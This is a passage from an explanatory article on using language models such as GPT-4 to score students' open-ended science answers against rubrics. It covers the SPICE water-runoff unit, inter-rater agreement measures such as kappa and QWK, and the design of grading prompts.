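# Scoring Open-Ended Science Answers in Schools with Language Models and Teachers

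## Open-ended questions in school science and how they are scored

An open-ended question asks students to answer in their own words, with anything from a phrase to a paragraph. Teachers score the answers with a rubric, which is a set of written rules for what an answer must contain to earn each point or level. Scoring is slow because students can express the same idea in many ways and are often only partly right. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do some of this scoring. A model grader is a language model instructed or trained to score answers with a rubric.

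Most of this research in school science concerns formative assessment, which takes place during teaching and helps teacher and student decide what to do next. FAST SCASS, a collaborative of US states, defines it as "a planned, ongoing process used by all students and teachers during learning and teaching", as reproduced in the Arizona Department of Education's *Formative Assessment process*. The collaborative's *Revising the Definition* (2017) explains that the evidence is used to adjust learning strategies, goals or the next steps in teaching. Summative assessment comes at the end of a unit and feeds into decisions such as grades and promotion to the next year. According to the National Research Council's *Developing Assessments for the Next Generation Science Standards* (2014), the key difference is how people use the information, so the same question could serve either purpose.

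A wrong score on a formative question may not affect the student's marks, but it still does harm. *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, 2024) points out that a score that is too low can discourage a student from studying and reduce the teacher's confidence in the grader. If the score is too high, the student misses help they needed.

The Next Generation Science Standards, which US states developed and published in 2013, give teachers a reason to ask for explanations as well as facts. Each standard combines three dimensions, described on the standards' website in *The Three Dimensions of Science Learning*. Disciplinary core ideas are the main ideas of a field, such as how water moves over land. Science and engineering practices are what scientists and engineers do, such as building models. Crosscutting concepts, such as cause and effect, apply in every field. A student who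 uses a diagram to explain why a paved yard floods uses all three dimensions at once, while picking the right definition of "runoff" from a list would show very little of that. The National Research Council noted that existing science tests were not designed to measure this combination. Its report recommended a mix of question formats, including ones where students supply their own answers, according to the American Educational Research Association's notice *NRC* (2013).

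### Rubrics and where they come from

A holistic rubric assigns one level to the whole answer, while an analytic rubric assigns a separate score, called a subscore, to each part. Wu and colleagues present both kinds for a middle-school question in which a girl drops red-coated chocolate candies into dishes of cold, room-temperature and hot water. Students have to build a model of what the water and dye particles are doing in each dish.

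The holistic rubric for this question has three levels. A Proficient answer "fully" identifies both kinds of particle and their motion, while a Developing answer does so "partially". The analytic rubric splits the same content into separate rules. Three of them cover whether the key to the student's model identifies the water and dye particles, whether the key identifies their motion, and whether the student shows the particles moving faster in hotter water. A fourth requires only a meaningful sentence. If one student labels every particle but leaves out the motion, and another shows the motion but forgets to label the dye, both would probably be scored as Developing. Only the subscores would show the teacher that the two students need different help.

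*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026), a study of physics exams, treats analytic scoring as essential for diagnosing strengths and misconceptions in science and mathematics. It also argues that loose overall descriptions force both human and machine scorers to guess at the standard. The word "partially," for example, leaves the standard unclear. But under an analytic rubric, a correct idea outside the listed rules earns nothing.

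Evidence-centered design is a method for deciding, before students see a question, which parts of an answer deserve a point. As Cohn, T S and colleagues (2025) describe it in *CoTAL*, designers first state what students should know and be able to do, then work out what observable signs would show it, and finally build a task that brings out those signs.

To test whether students know that water neither vanishes nor comes from nowhere, designers can draw a picture in which more water soaks into the ground than fell as rain, then ask students what they would change. A student who knows this should object to the extra water. One question in the SPICE unit works this way.

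### The SPICE unit on water runoff

SPICE (Science Projects Integrating Computing and Engineering) is a three-week unit on water runoff for US middle schools. Two of the most detailed studies of model graders in school science use answers from it. Researchers at SRI International, Vanderbilt University and the University of Virginia led the project (McElhaney, Biswas and colleagues, *Aligning Next-Generation Curriculum and Assessment Design Across Science, Engineering, and Computational Thinking*). Students redesign their schoolyard to reduce runoff after a storm, within limits on cost and accessibility. They start with physical experiments, develop a conceptual model of runoff, turn the model into a computer program, and use the program to test their designs. Students take seven formative assessments during the unit, and Vanderbilt University (2024) credits teachers with developing several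 of its assessments.

The underlying principle is conservation of matter. Rain that lands on a surface either soaks in or runs off, so the two amounts have to add up to the rainfall.

The first set of questions concerns a diagram by a fictitious student called Taylor, in which arrows of different sizes stand for rainfall, absorption and runoff. The diagram has two mistakes. The absorption arrow is bigger than the rainfall arrow, so more water enters the ground than fell from the sky, and the runoff arrow points uphill. Cohn, Hutchins and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Prompting Approach with LLMs for Evaluating Students' Formative Assessment Responses*, studied three questions about it:

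- Q1 asks what the different arrow sizes mean, for one point.
- Q2 asks for two things the diagram explains well, for four points.
- Q3 asks for two things the student would change, also for four points.

In Q2 and Q3, half of the points go to science concepts and half to the scientific reasoning behind them. On Q3, a student who writes that the arrow sizes need to change earns a concept point. A student who adds that the ground cannot absorb more water than fell on it also earns the reasoning point.

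Three further tasks, which Cohn and colleagues examined in *CoTAL*, carry the same principle into computing and engineering. The Rules Task asks students to write it as three if-then rules. Every surface has an absorption limit, the most water it can take in. If the rainfall is below the limit or equal to it, the ground absorbs all of the rain and runoff is zero. If the rainfall is above the limit, the ground absorbs up to the limit and the rest runs off:

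$$\text{runoff} = \text{rainfall} - \text{absorption limit}$$

If three inches of rain fall on a surface that can absorb two, one inch runs off. Each of the three rules is worth three points: one for the condition, one for the absorption value and one for the runoff value. A student who writes only the "equal to" rule and gets it completely right scores three out of nine.

In the Debugging Task, students read a program that a fictional classmate has assembled from code blocks and describe its five errors. One is the same mistake as Taylor's oversized arrow. When rainfall is less than the absorption limit, the program still sets absorption to the limit, so more water enters the ground than fell.

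The Engineering Task is about fair tests. Morgan, another fictional student, has tested two schoolyard designs under different amounts of rain, and students must explain whether the results show which design is better. The results don't show this, because a design that received less rain may have less runoff for that reason alone. The whole answer gets one score from 0 to 4, so the rubric is holistic in form, although its levels name quite specific content. Any answer of "yes" gets 0. One student chose the second design "because it's cheaper and has less runoff". This answer shows some grasp of the design constraints, but its score of 0 does not reflect that.

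One rubric line from each question and task, in paraphrase:

| Question or task | Points available | A line from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | Arrow size represents the amount of water |
| Q2 | 4 | Arrow Size: the diagram does a good job of using arrow size to show the amount of water |
| Q3 | 4 | Runoff Direction: the runoff arrow points the wrong way |
| Rules Task | 9 | R9: in the "greater than" rule, runoff equals rainfall minus the absorption limit |
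| Debugging Task | 5 | D3: in the "less than" condition, absorption should equal rainfall |
| Engineering Task | 4 | 3 points: the designs cannot be compared because the tests used different rainfall |

Scoring Q1 to Q3 takes nine decisions per student, or 234 for a class of 26. Trained people do not always make these decisions the same way.

### What a model grader receives and returns

A model grader gets all its information about a grading task from a prompt, a block of text containing the instructions, the question, the rubric, any necessary background, and the student's answer. For the Debugging Task, Cohn and colleagues had to convert the picture of the faulty program to text before the model could use it. The model outputs text that includes at least a score. In the SPICE studies, it also includes a short justification for each score.

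*Leveraging a human-in-the-loop, chain-of-thought prompting approach to generate feedback* (2023), an earlier and longer account of the Q1 to Q3 study, includes a complete output from OpenAI's GPT-4 for one student's answer to Q3. The student wanted to change the direction of the runoff arrow "because the run off goes into the stream", and to change "how much absorption there is". GPT-4 went through the four subscores in order, quoting the student's words wherever it awarded a point. It gave three points out of four, one each for the runoff direction, the reason for that direction, and arrow size. It gave no point for reasoning about arrow size because the student gave no reason for that change. Every subscore matched the human scorer's.

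In zero-shot prompting, the language model gets the instructions and the rubric but no scored answers. Few-shot prompting adds some scored answers to show how to apply the rubric. Cohn and colleagues used four to twelve per question in their 2024 study. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its reasons before the score, often by giving it examples that include both.

All of these methods leave the model unchanged, so a teacher can move to a new question by changing the text of the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on scored answers, which adjusts the internal numbers that determine its output. Wu and colleagues note that developers may need thousands of scored answers to a single question, and collecting them is expensive.

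### From trained engines to prompted models

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) traces automated scoring back to Project Essay Grade, a 1960s system that relied on features such as word counts, and then to e-rater and the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which added more language analysis in the 1990s and 2000s. Those programs scored essays, but science answers had to be scored for their content, and the testing organisation ETS developed c-rater-ML to do this. It learned to score a question from answers that people had already scored. Later engines used neural networks already trained on large amounts of general text, such as Google's BERT. Riordan, Bichler and colleagues compared the two approaches on real formative science answers and found that the neural methods could match or beat the feature-based ones. But these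 engines still had to learn from scored answers, and they typically returned a number with no explanation. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made it practical to describe the scoring task in a prompt and get reasons back with the score. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports that prompted graders' science scores fell within one point of the human score 98.0% of the time, though exact matches were less common and the graders tended to score too high.

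### Matching the score and matching the reasons

Grading alignment is how closely a model grader's scores and reasoning match those of the people whose rubric it applies. Most studies measure agreement on scores, which are easier to compare, so they can miss faulty reasoning behind a matching score.

Wu and colleagues tested this by asking Mixtral, an open model from 2023, to write its own analytic rubrics for 12 middle-school science questions. They measured how well its rules matched the experts' rules, on a scale where 1 is a complete match. With expert rubrics for the other 11 questions as examples, Mixtral reached 0.66. When the researchers also included up to five scored student answers, the match dropped to 0.35. The scored answers had led Mixtral to rely more on keywords. One of its rules required only that the student's model "shows the water molecules before and after heating",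 without requiring it to show what heating does to them.

Mixtral then scored student answers using each set of rules. Its accuracy was 49.4% with the better rules and 48.4% with the worse ones. Accuracy alone would have shown almost no difference between a rubric that tested understanding and one that rewarded keywords. Mixtral was a poor grader either way, and newer models may well behave differently, so the exact figures matter less than the finding that rubrics of different quality can produce nearly the same accuracy. Wu and colleagues report that better rubrics went with higher accuracy across their six conditions (a rank correlation of 0.94), but most of that gain came from having any analytic rubric at all, since accuracy without one was only 35%.

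Hua and colleagues compared the scores and reasons that language models and people gave for emails by 30 US college students of Chinese. They measured score agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed best with the human rater who had also written down reasons, at 0.86. When model and rater gave the same score, though, another OpenAI model, o1, gave the explanations most similar to the rater's, despite an overall score agreement of only 0.66. This is weak evidence that o1 reasoned more like the rater, because the similarity measure picks up shared vocabulary as well as shared reasoning. Similarity also tended to be higher when model and rater were a point apart, which would be surprising if it measured shared reasoning well.

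When scoring the SPICE answers, GPT-4 often treated the word "because" as a sign of scientific reasoning. *Leveraging a human-in-the-loop, chain-of-thought prompting approach to generate feedback* describes a student who wrote on Q2 that the big arrow stood for absorbed water "because it shows that the water is going down". That clause only describes the picture, so the human scorers withheld the reasoning point, but GPT-4 awarded it. Treating "because" this way still produces a correct score whenever a student follows the word with proper reasoning, so the problem could go unnoticed through a long run of correct scores.

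Cohn and colleagues found the opposite mismatch on the Rules Task. In one case, GPT-4 picked out the right part of a correct answer, cited the rubric line it satisfied, and still withheld the point.

For a final grade, the score matters most. During a unit, students read the explanation and teachers may plan the next lesson around it, so a correct score with a bad explanation can still mislead both. Checking explanations can achieve only so much, because people can compare only what a model writes down, and Cohn and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that it was an open question how far, if at all, those written explanations guide the score.

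## Why people score the same answer differently and how they reach agreement

Researchers need defensible human scores before they can check a model grader against them. Two people scoring the same answer with the same rubric often award different points, and usually neither has been careless. According to *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, scorers differ in how severe they are, how they read ambiguous reasoning and how consistently they apply the criteria.

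### Answers that divide scorers

Some answers are too vague to score with confidence. On the Engineering Task, one student wrote, "Morgan needs to check how other amounts of rainfall affect her design." The student may have noticed that Morgan's two tests used different amounts of rainfall, which earns 3 points, or may only have thought that Morgan should run more tests, which does not. Cohn and colleagues discussed this distinction at length before settling on the stricter reading.

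On the Debugging Task, another student wrote, "In the third rule, it should be rainfall instead of the absorption." Students often referred to the program's conditions by the numbers of their own rules from the Rules Task, so the scorer has to work out which part of the program the student means to decide whether to give the point.

Other answers are partly right and partly wrong. Suppose a student says that Taylor's diagram does a good job of showing "rain coming down from the sky and running off up the hill". The first half describes something the diagram gets right, and the second half praises one of its mistakes. One scorer gives the point for the first half, while another feels that the second half cancels it. Cohn and colleagues found several such answers on Q2. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?*, Henkel, Boxer and colleagues (2024) also found that practising teachers marking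 short science and history answers typically disagreed when a student had part of the correct information but left out something important, or added something wrong or irrelevant.

A scorer may also have to decide how much understanding to read into a few words. When Q2 asked what the diagram did well, one student answered that the arrow represents "the amount of absorption". This student arguably understood what arrow size means, which the Arrow Size point rewards, but the absorption arrow is one of Taylor's two mistakes. Both scorers withheld the point, although the researchers later decided that Q2 needed rewriting. A teacher who mainly wants to know whether students can read the arrows could reasonably have awarded the point.

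Sometimes the rubric does not cover a case. The Engineering Task gives 2 points to a student who rejects the comparison because the designs violate constraints, such as the cost limit. A student might write, "No, because neither design does what it is supposed to." This suggests a general grasp of constraints but doesn't name one, and the rubric did not specify whether that was enough. The two SPICE scorers had trouble with such answers and eventually agreed to accept them. Spelling can cause the same problem. Henkel and colleagues suggest that some of their teachers may have insisted on the correct spelling of key terms while others did not.

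Classroom teachers also know their students, and researchers usually don't. If a student explained conservation of matter aloud on Monday and writes only "the arrow is too big" on Tuesday, the teacher may fill in the missing reason. One teacher whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed described thinking, "I know, they meant that, even though they didn't say it". The same teacher found it much easier to read strangers' answers literally. The teacher regarded filling in meaning as a lapse, and it is one when scoring against a rubric. It may not be one when deciding what to teach next, because Monday's explanation is also evidence of what the student understands.

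### What teachers value in an answer

Some disagreements come from teachers' own standards rather than from the wording of the answer or the rubric. In *An Investigation of How Teachers Score Constructed-Response Mathematics Assessment Tasks*, Wang and Cai had 274 teachers and trainee teachers in China and the United States score the same 28 answers. Sixth-grade students had written the answers, and every one reached a correct result or a reasonable estimate by a suitable method. The researchers chose a general rubric, from 0 for no understanding to 4 for correct and complete understanding, so that the teachers' own standards would show.

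The practising Chinese elementary teachers and US middle-school teachers gave nearly identical average scores, 3.60 and 3.62, to answers that used algebra or arithmetic. On eight answers that relied on drawings or other concrete methods, the Chinese teachers averaged 2.91 and the US teachers 3.58. Interviews with 20 of the teachers suggested that the Chinese teachers scored these answers lower because they wanted students to learn more general strategies. Most US teachers knew that drawing was slow and unsophisticated but valued it for showing how the student was thinking.

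Teachers in the same country also disagreed. Nearly a third of the US teachers gave 0 or 1 to a student who took an uncommon approach to a problem with several correct answers. A more specific rubric would presumably have reduced the disagreement. But Wang and Cai point out that teachers marking their own classes sometimes have no written criteria and rely instead on "invisible criteria" in their minds.

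### Changes in a scorer's severity over time

People can also disagree with their own earlier scores. They get tired, and a run of weak answers can make the next one look better than it is. Researchers call a gradual change in severity "drift". Drift is unfair to students because the same answer can earn more or less depending on where it sits in the pile.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US testing programme, compares science results across years, so drift could make students appear to have improved or declined when only the scoring had changed. To guard against this, its scorers rescore answers from earlier assessments. Staff also monitor each scorer's performance during scoring.

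*Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) examined whether undergraduates could learn to score as their instructor did, and whether they stayed consistent. Most agreed with their own earlier scores about as well as they agreed with the instructor. One undergraduate agreed less with their own earlier scores, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.66, than with the instructor, at 0.73. The gap could be chance, since the confidence interval around the 0.66 ran from 0.56 to 0.76, which includes 0.73. It also isn't clear evidence of drift, because low self-agreement could mean that the scorer became harsher, became more lenient or was just erratic.

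A biology study from Israel had more encouraging results. For *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) brought back an expert who had used their ten-part rubric a few years earlier. After a short refresher, the expert scored 304 new answers and differed from the rubric's author by an average of 0.2 parts per answer on one question and 0.3 on the other. So scorers can still agree closely after a long gap when the rubric is explicit and they talk before they start. But because the study compared the expert with a colleague, it would miss any drift the two shared.

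### The agreement procedure

Scorers who disagree can work towards a shared reading of the rubric. Cohn and colleagues did this for Q1 to Q3 and used nearly the same procedure for the later SPICE tasks:

1. Two people score the same random 20% of the answers independently.
2. They compute Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance.
3. They discuss each answer that they scored differently until they settle on a score. The result is the consensus score.
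4. They record why they disagreed. A reason that keeps coming up, and leads them to score similar answers differently, is a sticking point.
5. If kappa is below 0.70, they score another random sample and go through the same steps.
6. Once kappa reaches 0.70, one person scores the remaining answers alone.

For example, if a student mentions design constraints without naming one, one scorer might give 2 points and the other 1. They discuss it, decide that a general mention is enough, and write the decision down. In the next sample, both should give 2 points to any similar answer. The researchers also kept their points of disagreement to use in GPT-4's instructions, because they expected the model to have trouble with the same answers.

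In the 2024 study, kappa had to exceed 0.7 on every subscore, so disagreement over a single rule could delay a whole question. This is stricter than requiring an average of 0.7, which would allow high agreement on easy subscores to offset low agreement on another.

In the Israeli study, two experts first scored and discussed about 5% of the 669 students' responses together, then scored another 20% separately to measure their agreement. Discussing responses first lets scorers find the obvious gaps in a rubric before they compute kappa, so their first kappa will probably be higher than if they had scored separately from the start.

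The stopping rule has a weakness, because two people who keep drawing samples until one passes will sometimes stop on a sample that passed by chance. For the Engineering Task, 20% of the answers is only about 32, and kappa can vary a good deal by chance in a sample that small.

### Kappa and quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers that two people score alike. The trouble is that two people who awarded points at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

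$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of answers on which the scorers agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each awards the point. The scale is the same as for QWK, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Suppose scorers A and B have each scored 100 answers for one point:

| | B gives the point | B refuses the point | Total |
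|---|---|---|---|
| A gives the point | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A refuses the point | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.80. A gives the point to 25% of answers and B to 35%, so by chance both would give it to 0.25 × 0.35 = 8.75% of them. Both would refuse it to 0.75 × 0.65 = 48.75%. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 57.5%, and so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.575}{1 - 0.575} = \frac{0.225}{0.425} \approx 0.53$$

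Although these two scorers agree on 80% of the answers, their kappa of 0.53 is low enough that they would have to do another round. The table also shows that B is the more lenient scorer, which kappa does not capture. That difference alone limits how well they can agree. Even if B had given the point to everyone who got it from A, kappa would have reached only 0.76, because B gave ten more points than A.

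Kappa can be low despite high agreement when few students earn a point. Suppose two scorers grade 100 answers. Both give the point to 5 answers, and neither gives it to 85. They disagree on the other 10, with each scorer giving the point to 5 of them. They agree on 90% of the answers, but they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. This matters for the reasoning points in SPICE, which most students did not earn.

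Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for a rubric with several levels. QWK weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

To get $D_{\text{observed}}$, take the difference between the two scorers' scores for each answer, square it, and average the squares over all the answers. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average expected by chance, given how often each scorer gives each score. On the Engineering Task, which has scores from 0 to 4, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement, and a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much. When an answer can earn only 0 or 1 point, every disagreement is the same size, so QWK equals kappa.

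The level of agreement reported can depend heavily on the measure used. Cohn and colleagues report that the two human scorers on the Engineering Task had a kappa of 0.84 and a QWK of 0.975. A reader who compared one study's QWK with another study's kappa could easily mistake the gap between the measures for a difference between the scorers.

### How well people agree in practice

Of the three questions about Taylor's diagram, Q1 took Cohn and colleagues two rounds of scoring and discussion, Q2 took three and Q3 took one. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the difference. Taylor got more than two things right in the diagram, so students could answer Q2 in many ways, and many answered vaguely. For Q3, there were only two errors to find.

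Henkel and colleagues recruited 38 volunteers from the users of Carousel, a British quiz website. All were current teachers of the subject they marked. Two of them judged each student's answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers report no joint training. Large testing programmes, by contrast, train their scorers and check their work. The figures for an international test of eighth-grade science come from TIMSS & PIRLS's *TIMSS 2011 Within-country Scoring Reliability for the Eighth Grade Constructed-response Science Items*, and those for the 2009 US national science assessment come from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES).

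| Scorers | What they scored | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers (Cohn and colleagues) | SPICE Rules Task | kappa 0.86 |
| Two researchers (Cohn and colleagues) | SPICE Debugging Task | kappa 0.74 |
| Two researchers (Cohn and colleagues) | SPICE Engineering Task | kappa 0.84 |
| Two biology education experts (Gurin Schleifer and colleagues) | 130 biology responses, ten yes-or-no categories | kappa 0.89 to 0.98 per category |
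| Practising teachers (Henkel and colleagues) | 1,710 science and history answers, correct or incorrect | kappa 0.75 (87% agreement) |
| Test scorers in Australia (TIMSS & PIRLS) | Eighth-grade science questions | 93% on average, 70% on the worst question |
| US national test scorers (NCES) | Two eighth-grade science questions | 95% and 87% |

The biology experts agreed most closely. They had scored together beforehand, and their rubric reduced each explanation to ten yes-or-no decisions. The Debugging Task also has yes-or-no decisions, but its kappa was the lowest of the three SPICE tasks, perhaps because scorers had to work out which line of code a student meant. The Engineering Task's kappa of 0.84 may slightly overstate its scorers' reliability. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for how easy the answers are to score, and 101 of the 161 students in the whole set scored 0, the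 score for any answer of "yes".

Surprisingly, teachers with no reported joint training agreed about as well as the researchers on the Debugging Task. The teachers had a simpler job, since they only had to decide whether a short quiz answer was correct. But Henkel and colleagues had already removed blank answers and any that matched the model answer exactly. Nearly everyone would have scored those alike, so the teachers would probably agree more often across a normal set of answers. Because the simpler job probably raised agreement and the removal probably lowered it, it is hard to tell from the 0.75 how much joint training helps. Finding out would require giving the same science answers and rubric to teachers with and without that training, which none of these studies did.

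Training and supervision do not remove every disagreement. In Australia, two scorers gave different scores to 30% of the answers on the international test question with the least agreement.

### What a consensus score is worth

Researchers usually treat the human score as the correct one when they test a model. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of essay-scoring studies, does this too but warns that human scorers disagree with each other. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which tested models on answers from economics and medical students, states that its results are relative to the human ratings and don't show whether the models' scores are objectively correct.

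In the agreement procedure, two people discuss their disagreements on a sample of answers and then one of them scores the rest, so most of the scores used as the standard are not consensus scores. If about half the students earn a given point, a kappa of 0.70 means that the two scorers still differ on 15 answers in every 100. The discussion should reduce that number afterwards, but nobody measures by how much. Cohn and colleagues describe a model's agreement as "moderate" from 0.6 and "strong" from 0.8, so on that scale the people who set the standard need only moderate agreement.

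Their study also gives a rough idea of how often the human scores used as the standard are wrong. The lead author, who had not helped write the rubric or score the answers, reviewed 22 cases in which GPT-4 and the human scorer disagreed, and sided with GPT-4 in three. This suggests that some of a model's apparent errors are actually mistakes by the human scorers, although it is only one reviewer's opinion, and that reviewer had helped develop the grading method. The review covered only disagreements, so it could not detect mistakes that the human and the model had both made.

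Henkel and colleagues set their standard differently, by asking a third teacher to break the tie whenever two disagreed. They compare GPT-4's kappa of 0.70 against the tie-broken scores with the teachers' kappa of 0.75 against each other, and conclude that the model came close to human performance. But this comparison doesn't show how well an individual teacher matched the tie-broken scores. When the first two teachers agreed, which was 87% of the time, both matched the final score. In the other 13% of cases, one of them did. An individual teacher therefore matched the final score about 93.5% of the time on average, while GPT-4 matched it 85% of the time. The teachers had an advantage because their own votes helped decide the final score, but the model was probably still further behind than the two kappas suggest.

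A more basic limit is that a consensus records what particular people agreed to accept. In both SPICE studies, the scorers were two of the paper's authors, although teachers helped design the assessments and rubrics for the later tasks. Accepting a general mention of constraints was sensible, but a teacher who had just spent a lesson on naming them could sensibly decide not to accept it. One interviewed teacher wanted more than the Q1 rubric requires. If told that the arrow sizes mean three different quantities, this teacher would want to know "what are those quantities". The teacher was suggesting a follow-up question and wasn't objecting to the score, but another teacher might add naming the quantities to the rubric.

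A model that matches the consensus has matched one defensible reading of the rubric. A teacher who plans to use the grader would benefit from scoring a few dozen answers first to see where their reading differs.

### Whether human agreement predicts model performance

If two people struggle to agree on how to score an answer, it seems likely to be hard for a model to score too. Cohn and colleagues suggested in 2024 that human agreement might give a rough idea of how well a model will do, and called for a quantitative test. *Balancing Cost and Quality* (2022) had already cited earlier work in which questions with higher human agreement were better suited to automated scoring.

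The SPICE results fit the suggestion only loosely. When GPT-4 had the rubric but no scored examples, its QWK was 0.85 on Q3, 0.68 on Q1 and 0.65 on Q2. The human scorers' results followed the same order, with one round needed for Q3, two for Q1 and three for Q2. But when GPT-4 had the researchers' full set of examples and corrections, its QWK was higher on Q1 (0.95) than on Q3 (0.90). On the later tasks, the Debugging Task came last for both people and GPT-4, but people agreed slightly better on the Rules Task than on the Engineering Task, while GPT-4 did better on the Engineering Task. With only three tasks, the same task would come last on both lists a third of the time by chance.

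A much larger test found no link. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which many kinds of language models scored the same ten school questions on science and reading. After allowing for differences between models, studies and training methods, Hardy estimated the effect of human agreement on model agreement at 0.00. Some of the questions that people found easiest to score were among the hardest for the models. Hardy's explanation is that people disagree because a rubric is incomplete or an answer is ambiguous, whereas models often make mistakes because of children's spelling or small changes in the wording of their instructions.

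This result is less conclusive than it may seem, because the 890 results cover only ten questions and so only ten human agreement figures. The interval around Hardy's estimate runs from −0.27 to 0.28, so there could still be a moderate link in either direction between human agreement and model performance. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2024) suggests a weak link at most. Across ten sets of short answers, ChatGPT's QWK was mostly in the 0.70s, even on four sets where human scorers reached the high 0.80s or the 0.90s, though its best result, 0.81, was on one of those four.

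Low human agreement is still a useful warning, because it means there is no settled standard for a model to match. High agreement is less informative, because it shows that people who have discussed a rubric can apply it consistently, but a model may still fail to. For the Israeli biology answers, the two experts' kappas were 0.89 to 0.98, and they agreed about as well on half-right answers as on very good or very bad ones. The models tested did much worse on the half-right answers.

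## Writing the instructions for a model grader

When two people have settled their disagreements over a rubric, part of how they agreed to interpret it remains unwritten. Much of the work of building a model grader is writing that interpretation into its prompt.

### The parts of a prompt

A grading prompt usually starts by giving the model a role. In 2024, Cohn and colleagues told GPT-4 to act as a middle-school teacher evaluating students' answers. In *Applying Large Language Models and Chain-of-Thought for Automatic Scoring* (2023), Lee, Latif and colleagues used GPT-4 to score 1,650 middle-school answers to six questions about heat and particles. All six versions of their prompt asked it to act as "an impartial science teacher", so their results can't show whether that line helps.

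The question and the rubric come next. One of Lee and colleagues' questions is about Simone, who takes a hot shower and wonders what happens to the water vapour when it meets a cold mirror. The rubric in the prompt has two components:

- Component A: the substance changes from a gas to a liquid.
- Component B: it does so because the particles slow down or lose kinetic energy.

An answer with both components is Proficient, an answer with one is Developing, and an answer with neither is Beginning. This replaces a holistic judgment with two yes-or-no checks and a count, so the model does not have to interpret "partially."

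The context section gives the model background that a teacher in the room would already know. Students doing the Debugging Task referred to their own rules by number, so the prompt had to explain how that task related to the Rules Task. But more context also gives the model more details to confuse. When one student wrote about "the third rule", GPT-4 correctly identified this as the "greater than" condition but awarded the point for correcting the "less than" condition.

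General guidelines apply to every answer. For the Rules Task, Cohn and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the order in which students listed their three rules. The human scorers based such guidelines on the decisions they made while settling their own disagreements. Guidelines are easy to add, but GPT-4 didn't always follow them. Under the Engineering Task guidelines, merely wanting more tests was not enough for 3 points, but GPT-4 still gave 3 to the student who wrote that Morgan should check "other amounts of rainfall".

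The output format specifies what the model should return and in what order. Lee and colleagues asked for a short explanation followed by the level, which was in double square brackets so that a program could find it. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before it, so the explanation can influence the level only if it comes first.

With an analytic rubric, it is safer to ask the model for the subscores and add them up with ordinary software, which won't make addition mistakes. On the Rules Task with a plain prompt, GPT-4 added its own nine subscores incorrectly for 7 of 32 students, each time reporting a total one point too low. A better prompt reduced this to 2 of 32.

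### Scored examples and the reasons that go with them

Scored examples come last. Cohn and colleagues use answers that both human scorers had scored the same and answers that show a sticking point. They explain each score by loosely following a template: the student says X, the rubric states Y, so the score is Z.

One example in the Engineering Task prompt is an answer that earns all 4 points. The reasoning runs as follows:

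1. **The student says X.** The student answers no, points out that "Morgan has different inches of rainfall", and adds that "it is not equal or fair".
2. **The rubric states Y.** Four points require the student to say that the two tests used different rainfall and that this makes the comparison unfair. The first quotation meets the first requirement and the second quotation meets the other.
3. **The score is Z.** The answer earns 4.

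When the example explanations in the instructions quote the student, the model's own explanations usually do too, so a teacher can see which words earned the point.

In a sticking-point example, the reasons also have to include the decision that the scorers reached. If a student writes that "neither design does what it is supposed to", the reasons might be that this is a general mention of constraints and that the scorers accept a general mention, so the answer earns 2. If the example gave only the score, the model would have to infer why the answer earned it.

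The examples need some balance. For each point, Cohn and colleagues include at least one answer that earns it and one that doesn't. This is hard when every answer has four subscores, because an example that balances one subscore can unbalance another.

*Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* tested the effect of a one-sided set of examples. GPT-4o and four instructors scored handwritten exam answers by first-year university engineering students. One version of the prompt had only the rubric and instructions, and another added a single answer that had earned full marks. For middling answers, the intraclass correlation among all five scorers, where 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.77 and 0.90 without the example and between −0.09 and 0.14 with it.

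With the example, GPT-4o was harsher than the instructors on some answers and more lenient on others. One student's answer averaged 14.5 points from the instructors and between 3 and 6 from the model, depending on its settings. Another averaged 6.75 from the instructors and between 12.5 and 15.75 from the model. This part of the study used only ten answers, few of them of middling quality, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The example is still a plausible cause, because a perfect answer doesn't show where partial credit begins.

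Examples can also contradict the rubric. Lee and colleagues' prompt for the shower question includes a student who wrote that the molecules are "moving faster as they are turning into a gas". The human scorer rated this answer Developing. Read literally, though, it has neither component, because the student describes the vapour speeding up and becoming a gas when it should slow down and become a liquid. The scorer may have had a good reason for being generous, but the version of the prompt without written reasons gave GPT-4 no indication of what it was.

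### Active learning

The first draft of a prompt reflects the problems that people had with the answers, but a model will have problems of its own. Active learning is a way of finding and correcting them. In machine learning, the term usually means that a program picks the examples it wants people to label. Here a researcher does the picking:

1. Run the prompt on a validation set, which is a batch of answers that people have already scored and that are not in the prompt.
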